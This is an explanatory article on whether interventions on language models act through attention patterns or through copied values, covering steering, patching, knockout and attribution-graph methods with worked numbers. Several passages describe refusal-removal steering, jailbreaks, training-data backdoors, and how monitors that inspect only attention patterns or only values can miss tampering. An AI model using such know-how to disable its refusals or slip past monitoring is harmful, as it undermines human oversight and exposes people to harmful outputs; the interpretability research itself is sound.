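# Does an intervention change what a language model attends to, or only what it copies?

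## What is the difference between where a model looks and what it copies?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. A transformer contains many small attention units, called heads. Each head determines how much each earlier piece of text counts (where the model looks) and what information is carried over from it (what the model copies). Different weights in the network control these two operations, so one can change while the other stays the same.

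This distinction matters when people change a trained model's behaviour, for example by adding vectors to its internal activations, retraining it, writing manipulative prompts for it, or planting hidden triggers in its training data. If the model's answers change as a result, the cause may be that attention heads now read different places in the text, that they copy different content from the same places, or that something changed in parts of the network outside attention.

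### One token through one block

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". To produce a continuation, a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, and this is the only way layers exchange information.

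At the start, the residual stream of the last token, the second "Aunt", holds little more than the identity of the word. In the network's first block, several attention heads run in parallel. Each reads from the residual streams at this position and all earlier ones, then adds a vector to the stream of the second "Aunt". Only attention moves information between positions. The block's feed-forward sublayer, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then reads the updated vector at this position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream.

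Each later block does the same with its own weights, and GPT-3 had 96 of them. After the last block, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become probabilities. Along the way, heads have moved information about "Sally" to the second "Aunt", so "Sally" gets the highest probability.

Since every component only ever adds to the stream, the final scores break up into a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out: one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector, each multiplied by the unembedding matrix. (Real models also rescale the vector before each sublayer, a step that the simplest formulas leave out.)

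### One head in symbols

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, as a row vector. A head has four weight matrices, named query, key, value and output. For a reading position $i$ and a source position $j$ no later than $i$, the head computes a score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q \,(x_j W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

The vector $x_i W_Q$ is the query and $x_j W_K$ is the key. The score is large when the two point the same way. The number $d_h$ is the dimension of the head, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights:

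$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

These weights are the head's attention pattern. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of what each source position supplies:

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The query and key matrices affect only a head's attention pattern, while the value and output matrices affect only what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues named the first pair the QK circuit and the second pair the OV circuit. They argued that the two are separable with a thought experiment in which one runs a model, records all its attention patterns, and then runs it again with the patterns held at the recorded values. Later researchers based their main method for separating the two circuits' effects on this procedure.

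Elhage and colleagues frequently saw this separation cause errors in their trained one-layer transformers. For example, a head may learn to attend back to "keep" in order to complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The OV circuit writes the same output for "keep" whether the word attending to it is "in" or "at". A head that raises the probability of both correct phrases must therefore also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

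### What the softmax does to a change

Suppose a head reads from three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. For simplicity, let the content each token supplies, $x_j W_V W_O$, be a single number, with values 10, 0 and −10 respectively.

| Change | Scores | Weights | Content supplied | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 10, 0, −10 | 5.8 |
| Add 5 to every score | 7, 6, 5 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 10, 0, −10 | 5.8 |
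| Add 1 to the third score | 2, 1, 1 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 10, 0, −10 | 3.6 |
| Lower the first token's content | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 6.8, 0, −10 | 3.6 |
| Add 3 to all content | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 13, 3, −7 | 8.8 |

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change a head's attention pattern, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Since only the differences between scores matter, even a large increase leaves the pattern unchanged unless some scores rise more than others. *Don't Lose Focus*, a paper on steering discussed below, describes attention shifting for this reason when altered queries line up differently with the differences between keys.

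The weights in each row also sum to 1, so when the third score rises, the other two tokens lose weight although their own scores have not changed. This is also why, in the last line of the table, adding 3 to everything the tokens supply adds exactly 3 to the output, as it would under any pattern. Two lines end in 3.6, one because the pattern changed and the other because the content changed, and nobody could tell which was which from the output alone.

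A head whose attention weights must sum to 1 has to assign them even when nothing in the text is relevant. Trained models tend to put the spare weight on a few tokens, often the first, which researchers call attention sinks. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), these tokens' contributions are nearly identical across positions and inputs, so together they act as a constant. The survey also reports that a GPT-2 model trained with an explicit constant of this kind developed no sinks. A large weight is therefore poor evidence of a large contribution. Elhage and colleagues accounted for this by plotting attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector at each source token.

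In some models, the attention weights on real tokens sum to less than 1. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, adds one learned extra score to each softmax and discards the weight it receives. Raising all the real tokens' scores by the same amount therefore does have an effect, because it shifts weight from the extra score to the real tokens.

### Heads feed one another

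The vector $x_j$ that a head reads in a later layer includes what earlier heads wrote there, so the later head's queries, keys and values can all depend on the earlier heads' output. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-, K- or V-composition, depending on which of the three the earlier head affects. Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention pattern, while V-composition changes only what it copies.

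The standard example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. If "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text and "Aunt" now appears again, the head raises the probability of "Sally". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the residual stream of the next token, so the stream at "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came just before. At the second "Aunt", the later head's query matches keys that mean "preceded by Aunt". The head therefore attends to "Sally", and its OV circuit copies "Sally" to the current position.

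If someone changes only what the early head writes, so that the residual stream at "Sally" holds "preceded by Uncle", the early head's attention pattern stays the same. The later head's pattern changes, however, because its key at "Sally" no longer matches. An intervention on values early in the network can therefore change attention in later layers, so knowing where the intervention was made is not enough to tell whether it acted through attention or through what was copied.

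The mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more complicated than this two-head sketch. The research group's earlier tracing method held attention patterns fixed, so it could show that the answer "Sally" came from the "Sally" token but not why the heads had read that token. Kamath and colleagues therefore decomposed the attention scores into interactions between features, which are directions in the activations that researchers can label with a concept. They found that the relevant heads were matching, among other things, a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed this feature from the "Sally" token, only where it fed into the QK circuits of a chosen set of heads (roughly 3–10% of all heads), the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

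Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found the two operations at different depths of a much larger network, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model had to say what one character believes a container holds. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final token from a run on one story into a run on a second story. Between layers 34 and 52, this patch made the model name the wrong drink from the second story, beer instead of coffee. The patch had copied a pointer to one of the two drinks, which redirected attention. Beyond layer 56, the same patch made the model name the drink from the first story, tea, because the heads had already fetched the content by then and the patch replaced it.

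### Where an intervention can enter

An intervention can act through attention in two ways. The *pattern route* is the part of its effect that comes from changes in attention patterns, and the *value route* is the part that comes from changes in values, with the patterns as they were. An intervention can also act through the MLPs, which work on each position separately, or stay in the residual stream until the unembedding turns it into word scores. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) ranked the connections through which one kind of intervention reached the output in three models. Almost all of the top connections led into values, MLPs and the unembedding rather than queries or keys.

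The intervention in that case was steering, which adds a fixed vector $s$, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$, to the residual stream while the model runs: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha s$. Steering changes the activations but not the weights or the prompt. The vector is often the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. Adding this vector makes the model refuse, and subtracting it makes the model comply.

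Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, keeps the original matrices and learns a small low-rank addition to some of them. Those matrices may be in the QK circuit, the OV circuit or the MLPs.

A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that the model answers a request it was trained to refuse, so it changes only the input. A backdoor involves both the weights and the input. Training plants a behaviour in the weights, and the behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, adding a few hundred malicious documents to the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

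These definitions don't determine whether an intervention changes what a model attends to or only what it copies. A jailbreak changes only the text, but new text produces both new keys and new values. Fine-tuning only the value matrices can change attention patterns in every later layer, just as altering the early head changed the induction head's attention pattern.

A monitor that checks only attention patterns, or only values, can miss tampering. Patterns are easier to inspect, because a pattern is a grid of weights that one can plot and read, whereas a value is a dense vector whose coordinates have no obvious meaning. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, observes that almost all interpretability work on attention since 2021 has read the pattern. But when Cheng and colleagues steered models towards or away from refusal while holding every attention pattern as it was without steering,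 steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. A monitor that compared attention patterns would have found no difference in those runs, although most of the harmful requests still got past the models' refusal. Conversely, the steering in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) acts on queries and works by rerouting attention, so a monitor that checked only the values at each token in the steered layer would miss it.

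## How can an experiment tell the two routes apart?

An intervention usually changes both a head's attention pattern and the values it reads, and the output shows only the combined effect. An experiment can separate the two effects by recomputing the output with only the pattern changed or only the values changed.

### Splitting the change in a head's output

Write $v_j$ for what source token $j$ supplies to a head ($x_j W_V W_O$ in the notation above) and $A_j$ for the weight on that token. The head's output is then $\sum_j A_j v_j$. Suppose an intervention changes the weights by $\Delta A_j$ and the values by $\Delta v_j$. Multiplying out the new output and subtracting the old one leaves three terms:

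$$\Delta \text{out} = \sum_j \Delta A_j\, v_j \;+\; \sum_j A_j\, \Delta v_j \;+\; \sum_j \Delta A_j\, \Delta v_j$$

The change in an attention head's output is the sum of the change in weights applied to the old values, the old weights applied to the change in values, and an interaction that can be nonzero only when both weights and values have changed.

For example, an attention head might read two tokens, the first with score 1 and value 1, and the second with score 0 and value 0. An intervention could swap the scores and raise the first token's value to 3.

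| What changes | Weights | Values | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.731, 0.269 | 1, 0 | 0.731 | |
| Only the pattern | 0.269, 0.731 | 1, 0 | 0.269 | −0.462 |
| Only the values | 0.731, 0.269 | 3, 0 | 2.193 | +1.462 |
| Both | 0.269, 0.731 | 3, 0 | 0.807 | +0.076 |

The separate changes add up to +1.000, but making both changes together gives +0.076, so the interaction is −0.924. It is negative because the head moved its attention away from the token whose value had grown.

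Patching the new pattern into the original run lowers the output by 0.462. Freezing the pattern at its old weights in the fully changed run raises the output from 0.807 to 2.193, so by this measure the new pattern was lowering it by 1.386. Both figures are correct, and they differ by exactly the interaction between the pattern and the values. The two measurements differ by the same amount for the values, which add 1.462 when patched in alone but 0.538 when measured by freezing them. Freezing the pattern also makes the intervention's total effect about nineteen times larger, so the share of an effect that survives freezing need not lie between 0 and 100%.

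The split is exact for one head's output. Later layers transform that output nonlinearly, so any change in the model's final answer that the two routes don't explain reflects both their interaction and these later transformations.

### What attention maps leave out

The easiest method is to compare plots of a head's attention pattern with and without the intervention. This measures only $\Delta A_j$. The weights sum to 1 both before and after the intervention, so the changes sum to 0. Moving weight between tokens that supply the same content doesn't change the head's output. Even when the output does change, the change may have no effect on later layers. A visible change in the pattern therefore need not cause the behaviour.

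In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with a single head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers. The QK circuit gave a number about 3.4 times the attention weight of the number one below it, and the OV circuit copied whatever the head attended to. Another part of the QK circuit shifted the attention scores slightly according to position. Deleting that part changed the scores, but average accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

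It is better to multiply each attention weight by the length of its vector, as Elhage and colleagues did. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) illustrates why with an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, applied this measure to BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions. BERT's heads put large weights on the separator tokens between passages, but those tokens contributed little. The heads tended to give separators the most weight where their vectors were shortest (the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary words). This would explain an earlier finding that changing the weights on separators did not affect BERT's predictions.

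However, a weighted vector's length doesn't reflect its direction. Two long vectors cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a short one may point in exactly the direction that a later layer reads. Ferrando and colleagues describe a variant that measures how close each weighted vector is to the head's total output. This variant still only describes a single run, so it can't show what would have happened if something in that run had been changed.

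Attention sinks make attention maps harder to compare. If an intervention lowers the weight on the first token from 0.95 to 0.90, the maps before and after look almost identical, even though the total weight on the rest of the text has doubled.

In 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied text models, mostly recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. The attention weights often did not match gradient-based measures of which words mattered, and for many inputs Jain and Wallace could find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for one input at a time while keeping the rest of the model fixed, so they had not shown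 that a trained model would produce such weights. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, the resulting weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler classifier. They also argued that an explanation can be plausible without being the only one.

If a different attention pattern gives the same answer, the model did not need its exact pattern, but the original pattern may still have influenced the answer.

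### Freezing a route, or patching it in

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the direction of copying matters. Copying from a run that shows a behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the copied part is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the replaced part is necessary for the behaviour. Freezing an attention pattern tests whether the change in the pattern is necessary, because the changed model runs with the unchanged model's pattern.

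Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain how patching and freezing differ. If a behaviour requires both the pattern and the values to change (an AND gate), patching in either one alone does nothing, while freezing either one removes the behaviour. If either change is enough (an OR gate), patching in either one produces the behaviour, while freezing only one does nothing. Cheng and colleagues froze every pattern and found that refusal steering kept most of its effect. This shows that steering mostly didn't need changed patterns, but it leaves open whether changed patterns alone would have had an effect.

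Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, ran the test in both directions. They studied looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, on the task of following links through a graph. A small learned layer altered the model's hidden state so that the next loop would advance one link, which raised accuracy from 39.2% to 99.7%. Copying only the altered run's attention patterns into the unaltered run raised accuracy to 61.6%, about 37% of the full gain. Holding the attention patterns in the altered run to those of the unaltered run cut accuracy to 68.1%, losing about 52% of the gain. The difference between patterns and values was much larger in Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model. Patching in the attention patterns of sixteen heads gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 for the full intervention, while patching in values alone gave none.

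Wu and colleagues also designed a test in which each route leads to a different answer. In one run, node C leads to D. In another, the walk starts at A, which leads to B, and C leads to E. The model normally answers B in the second run. If a head in that run receives the first run's pattern, it should look up C but read the second run's content, so the model should answer E. If the head receives the first run's whole output, the model should answer D. Copying the pattern produced E in 77.8% of cases in the graph models and 71.1% in Ouro, and copying the output produced D in 80.9% and 93.8%. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, since general damage to the model would not explain why it answers E.

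Values mattered more than attention weights in a different task. In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions and a retrieved text that partly contradicted them, such as instructions for vegan cooking and a tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone. They measured how strongly each model preferred valid answers to invalid ones early in its response. They then replaced the attention weights, the values or both with those from a run whose retrieved text fitted the instructions. The last column below shows the part of the improvement that neither replacement produced alone.

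| Model | Both replaced | Values only | Weights only | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.367 | 0.934 (68%) | 0.207 (15%) | 0.226 (17%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.175 | 1.472 (68%) | 0.265 (12%) | 0.438 (20%) |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.322 | 0.857 (65%) | 0.160 (12%) | 0.305 (23%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.694 | 1.400 (83%) | 0.144 (9%) | 0.150 (9%) |

In all four models, the leftover is larger than the contribution of the weights alone. It can also be negative. When Jiang and colleagues replaced only what came from the retrieved text, the two shares for Qwen3-14B added up to 111%, leaving a leftover of −11%.

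These figures describe attention at one step of the response, where the values already include the results of earlier layers. Jiang and colleagues found that much of the conflict signal came from positions outside the retrieved text. The wording at those positions was the same in both runs, so earlier attention must have carried the signal there. Even if values account for a large share of the effect at one step, attention patterns may still have changed earlier in the computation.

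### Freezing while the model writes

A model generates its answer one token at a time, so an experimenter has to freeze its attention patterns again at every step. For each new token, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without steering on the text so far and recorded all its attention patterns. They then ran it with steering on the same text, replaced the attention patterns in every layer with the recorded ones, and took the next token from this second run. To freeze the values instead, they did the same with the value vectors.

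Freezing the values removes all of the steering vector's effects on them, including changes that reach them through earlier heads and MLPs. To isolate the direct effect, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the steering vector only from the input to each head's value matrix. Comparing the two results separates the vector's direct contribution to the values from the changes that accumulate across layers.

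Freezing removes steering's influence on attention at the current step, but not its influence through words the model has already written. Once a steered model has begun its answer with "Sure", even the unsteered run has "Sure" in its context, and its attention patterns reflect that word. One remedy is to give both runs the same partial answer. Jiang and colleagues did this as a control, and the difference between their two conditions remained in all four models.

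Patching between different texts raises another difficulty. An attention pattern has one weight for each token, so the patterns from two runs line up when the text stays the same, as in steering and fine-tuning, but may not when a jailbreak lengthens or rewords the prompt. Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by constructing inputs with matching positions. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, copies activations only along the length the two texts share.

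### Patching queries, keys and values one at a time

If the attention pattern matters, patching the queries tests whether the change came from the reading position, and patching the keys tests whether it came from the tokens being read. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, describes a patch for the keys of a single head. The patch recomputes the head's scores on the image tokens using the original query and the keys from another run, and leaves the values and the scores on text tokens unchanged. The study's value patch combines new values with the original attention weights.

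Even this requires care in current models, because several heads often share one set of keys. In that study's model, four heads share each set, so overwriting the stored keys would change what all four attend to. Recomputing the scores for one head avoids this.

Some experiments patch keys and values together. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) does this in a transformer that writes two-digit answers. It replaces the keys and values that the output positions receive from one input token with those from another prompt. If the answer then matches the other prompt, that connection carries the information that determines the answer. But the test can't separate the effect of the keys from that of the values, because it changes both.

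### Cutting the connection

Attention knockout blocks the connection between chosen positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to trace how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They set the attention scores from the last position to the subject's tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those attention weights exactly 0. They did this in every head across a window of neighbouring layers, and moved the window through the network. The window was nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers.

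The experiment shows which tokens the last position needs to read, and at what depth. It can't show whether an intervention changed the pattern or the values, because blocking a connection removes the effect of both. In the two-token example above, blocking the first token leaves only the second, whose value is 0, so the output is 0 in all four rows of the table, whatever the intervention changed. The same limit applies to the knockout experiments on adversarial suffixes covered in a later section.

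A small effect is also hard to interpret, because information about the subject may have moved to other tokens in earlier layers, and the last position can still read it from those tokens. Knockout changes more than the connection it removes, because the softmax redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining tokens. If a head puts 0.95 of its weight on the first token and 0.03 and 0.02 on two others, blocking the first token raises those two to 0.6 and 0.4. The head's output then contains twenty times as much from each, which would rarely if ever happen without the intervention.

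### Scoring every connection at once

A large model has too many connections to patch one by one. For Qwen 3 8B, Cheng and colleagues counted 195,865 from the steered layer onwards, treating the query, key and value inputs of each head as separate destinations. They estimated the effect of each connection with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. For a connection from component $u$ to input $v$, the estimate is

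$$(u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{base}})^\top \, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\left(h + \tfrac{t}{T}\,\alpha s\right)$$

Here $m$ is the difference in score between the next token the model chooses with steering and the one it chooses without steering. The formula multiplies the change in what $u$ writes by the sensitivity of $m$ to $v$, averaged over ten strengths of steering. Counting how many of the top connections end in queries, keys or values gives a rough map of the routes.

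Averaging over several steering strengths matters for queries and keys. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to the scores hardly change the attention pattern, so the gradient there is close to 0 even if a larger change would redirect the head. Using several strengths gives the method more chances to detect such a shift. The method is still approximate, and because it scores each connection separately, it can miss effects that need several connections at once. Cheng and colleagues therefore checked the selected connections by running the steered model with all the others held at their unsteered activations.

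### Why attribution graphs hold attention fixed

An attribution graph is meant to show the whole computation behind one answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced Anthropic's version. It replaces a model's MLPs with a substitute built from features, and draws a graph whose edges show how much each feature adds to later ones. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input only if everything between features is linear. The softmax isn't linear, so the method fixes every attention pattern at the weights it had on that prompt. A head's output is then a sum of values with fixed weights, which is linear. Of the three terms in the split, the graph keeps the one with old weights on changed values and drops the two that contain $\Delta A_j$.

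So such a graph could not explain why the heads attended to "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the tokens of option B but did not show how the model had recognised that option as correct. They wrote that in many such cases this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

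Kamath and colleagues supplied the missing part four months later. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so if the residual stream at each position is a sum of feature vectors, $x_i = \sum_a f_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b g_b$, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{a,b} (f_a W_Q)(g_b W_K)^\top$$

Sorting the pairs by size shows which features at the two positions made the score high. The full version also includes terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Kamath and colleagues combined this with a measure of how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. In the multiple-choice question, the heads were responding to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. When the researchers suppressed that feature there and added it to another option, the model's answer shifted toward that option.

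A graph with fixed attention patterns can leave out much of how a model answers a question such as whether bananas are yellow. Whether the question contained "yellow" or "red", the answer depended on largely similar features of the word "banana", but different heads carried them. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and the other when it didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

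The method explains attention scores but not the final attention pattern. A token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, and finding out which of them lowered it still takes manual inspection. The method also loses some of the linearity that motivated the original graphs, because attributions through the MLPs now hold only near the particular prompt.

Later papers still differ in approach. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) fixes the attention patterns and notes that its graphs omit features' effects on them. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the shared query-key space into a few interpretable components. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* identifies signals that one part of a model writes and a later head uses to direct its attention. Its successor,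 *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traces circuits of these signals from a single run, without patching or a substitute model.

### Artificial activations and backup heads

Freezing and patching both combine activations that never occur together in an ordinary run. In the two-token example, the head's output is 0.731 before the intervention and 0.807 after it, but freezing the pattern produces 2.193. Later layers may never have received anything like it. If a behaviour persists despite such a mixture, there is good evidence that it didn't need the frozen part. If it disappears, the model may have needed that part or just malfunctioned. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer activations from a second real prompt to zeros, partly because they tend to keep the model closer to its normal range.

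Some methods patch only one direction of the residual stream vector, chosen to have the largest effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proves that such a patch can attract attention that replacing the whole vector would not. Let $a$ be the direction that raises a head's score for a token and $\Delta$ the difference between the two runs at that token. Replacing the whole vector changes the score by $a^\top \Delta$, while replacing only the best single direction changes it by $\tfrac{1}{2}(a^\top \Delta + \lVert a \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert)$. If $a$ has length 1, $\Delta$ has length 4 and they are perpendicular, replacing the whole vector does not change the score, but the optimized patch raises it by 2, which multiplies the token's weight relative to the others by about 7.4. Freezing the attention weights separates this artificial effect from what the patch does through the values.

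Other heads can also hide an effect by compensating for it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when an experimenter disables the head that normally does a job. In one study, backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head looked much less important than it was. Kamath and colleagues suspected similar compensation in their "Aunt Sally" experiment, where they had to alter many heads to stop the model from repeating the name. When they froze the patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

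## Does a steering vector change where the model looks?

Refusal steering mostly works without changes to attention patterns. This is partly because adding the same vector at every position always changes the values, while much of its effect on the attention scores cancels out.

### The algebra of one vector added everywhere

Suppose someone adds $\alpha s$ to the residual stream at every position, just before an attention head reads it. For a reading position $i$ and a source position $j$, the product of query and key becomes

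$$(x_i+\alpha s)W_Q\,\big((x_j+\alpha s)W_K\big)^\top$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms.

| Term | What it multiplies | Does it vary with the token being read? |
|---|---|---|
| $x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$ | original query, original key | Yes |
| $\alpha\, x_i W_Q W_K^\top s^\top$ | original query, the vector's key | No |
| $\alpha\, s W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$ | the vector's query, original key | Yes |
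| $\alpha^2\, s W_Q W_K^\top s^\top$ | the vector's query, the vector's key | No |

A term that doesn't vary with the token being read shifts all of the head's scores equally, so it cancels in the softmax. Steering can therefore change this head's pattern only through the product of the vector's query with each token's original key. *DISCO* (2025) proves the matching result for vectors added directly to a head's keys or queries. Adding the same vector to every key leaves the pattern unchanged, while adding one to the queries moves weight towards tokens whose keys have a larger product with it.

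On the value side nothing cancels. Each source position now supplies $(x_j+\alpha s)W_VW_O$, and because the weights sum to 1, the head's output is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O \;+\; \alpha\, sW_VW_O$$

The head adds $\alpha\,sW_VW_O$ to its output whatever its attention pattern is. Freezing the pattern can't remove this contribution.

But a steering vector's effect through the attention pattern can be large. Take the earlier example of a head with scores 2, 1 and 0, content 10, 0 and −10, and an output of 5.8. Suppose a steering vector adds 3 to each token's content and changes the query so that the third token's score rises by 2. The third token's weight then rises from 0.09 to 0.42, and the output falls to 3.0. The change in content raises the output by 3, while the change in the pattern lowers it by 5.8.

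The balance between the two routes also depends on the steering strength $\alpha$. Doubling $\alpha$ in this example doubles the values' contribution from 3 to 6. It also doubles the amount added to the third token's score, which multiplies that token's weight relative to the first by about 55 instead of 7.4.

### Where the cancellation fails

Real models normalize each position's vector before a head reads it. The models discussed here divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiply each dimension by a learned gain, $\gamma$. A token with a long vector therefore receives a smaller contribution from $s$ than a token with a short one. The terms that contain the steering vector's key now differ between tokens, so they no longer cancel exactly.

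The effect on the values changes only in size. Cheng and colleagues derived this by writing $c_j$ for the factor by which normalization scales position $j$. The steering vector's direct contribution to the head's output is then

$$\alpha\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,c_j\Big)\,(s\odot\gamma)W_VW_O$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors dimension by dimension. The attention pattern affects how much the head writes, but not the direction.

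Normalization can also weaken a steering vector. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a separate vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve its answers to maths problems. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached about 21% average accuracy, compared with 38.2% at layer 25. Accuracy largely recovered when they trained a vector just after layer 25's first normalization step instead of just before it.

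Rotary position encoding, which most current models use to represent word order, adds another complication. It rotates each query and key through an angle that depends on the token's position. The vector's key then differs from one position to the next, so the terms that would have cancelled instead depend on the distance between the query's token and the key's token. Rotary encoding does not rotate values, so the value route is unaffected.

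The algebra also assumes that every token receives the vector. If an experimenter adds it to just some tokens, only those tokens get the extra score from the vector's key, so they gain or lose attention weight relative to the others. The vector's contribution through the values is proportional to the head's total weight on the steered tokens, so a head that puts 0.2 of its weight on them receives a fifth of the full contribution.

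The change becomes less uniform in later layers, because heads and MLPs respond differently at each token. Sinii and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. One layer after steering in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change at each token had an average similarity of at least 0.8 to the mean change. For a vector added at the first layer, the similarity fell to about 0.3 before rising again near the end. In Llama 3.1 8B it fell as low as 0.24. The cancellation is therefore a fair approximation for the next attention layer but a poor one for much later layers.

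### Refusal steering with the patterns frozen

The algebra doesn't determine how large the pattern route is, so it has to be measured in a trained model. Cheng and colleagues measured it in April 2026 in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, all trained to follow instructions. At many layers and token positions, they computed the difference in average activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then kept the difference vector that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. That left between 11 and 16 layers, depending on the model, in which the vector could affect attention.

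They then steered at every token of the prompt and answer, subtracting the vector on 100 harmful requests and adding it on 100 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of requests that the model did not refuse. Steering works well when this figure is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.

| Condition | Harmful: Gemma | Harmful: Llama | Harmful: Qwen | Harmless: Gemma | Harmless: Llama | Harmless: Qwen | Average loss |
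|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 2 | 4 | 99 | 100 | 99.5 | |
| Full steering | 80 | 85 | 83 | 0 | 3 | 2 | |
| Patterns frozen | 74 | 70 | 70 | 3 | 14 | 7 | 8.83 |
| Values frozen | 6 | 25 | 33 | 57 | 99 | 49 | 64.00 |
| Vector removed from value inputs | 20 | 47 | 37 | 35 | 89 | 19 | 47.00 |
| Vector removed from MLP inputs | 57 | 9 | 50 | 29 | 53 | 62 | 45.17 |

The losses in the last column are percentage points, although Cheng and colleagues write them as percentages. Freezing the attention patterns removed, on average, about 10% of the effect steering had in each model. The reduction was larger for harmful requests in Llama and Qwen, at 18% and 16%. Changes in attention patterns therefore contributed to steering in these models, but most of the effect remained without them.

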